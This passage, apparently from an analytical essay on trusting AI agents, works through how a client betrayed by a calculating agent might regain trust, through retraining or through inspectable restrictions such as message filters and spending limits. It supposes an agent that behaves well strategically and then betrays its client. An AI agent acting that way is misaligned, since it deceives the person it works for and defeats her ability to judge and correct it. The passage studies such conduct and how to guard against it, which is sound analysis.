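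The remaining possibility is to change the agent. If a betrayal has convinced the client that her agent is calculating, no number of clean rounds should persuade her otherwise, but she may believe that retraining has changed it. The more she trusts the retraining, the fewer clean rounds she needs to see afterward. If she thinks it had an even chance of working, seven clean rounds at a betrayal payoff of 60 would again qualify the agent for the large order in the earlier example. If she thinks the chance was one in five, the agent would need eleven.

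A restriction she can inspect, such as a filter on sellers' messages or a fixed spending limit, requires less faith. It would not improve the agent's character, but she could use the agent again for any job where the restriction blocks the betrayal she fears.
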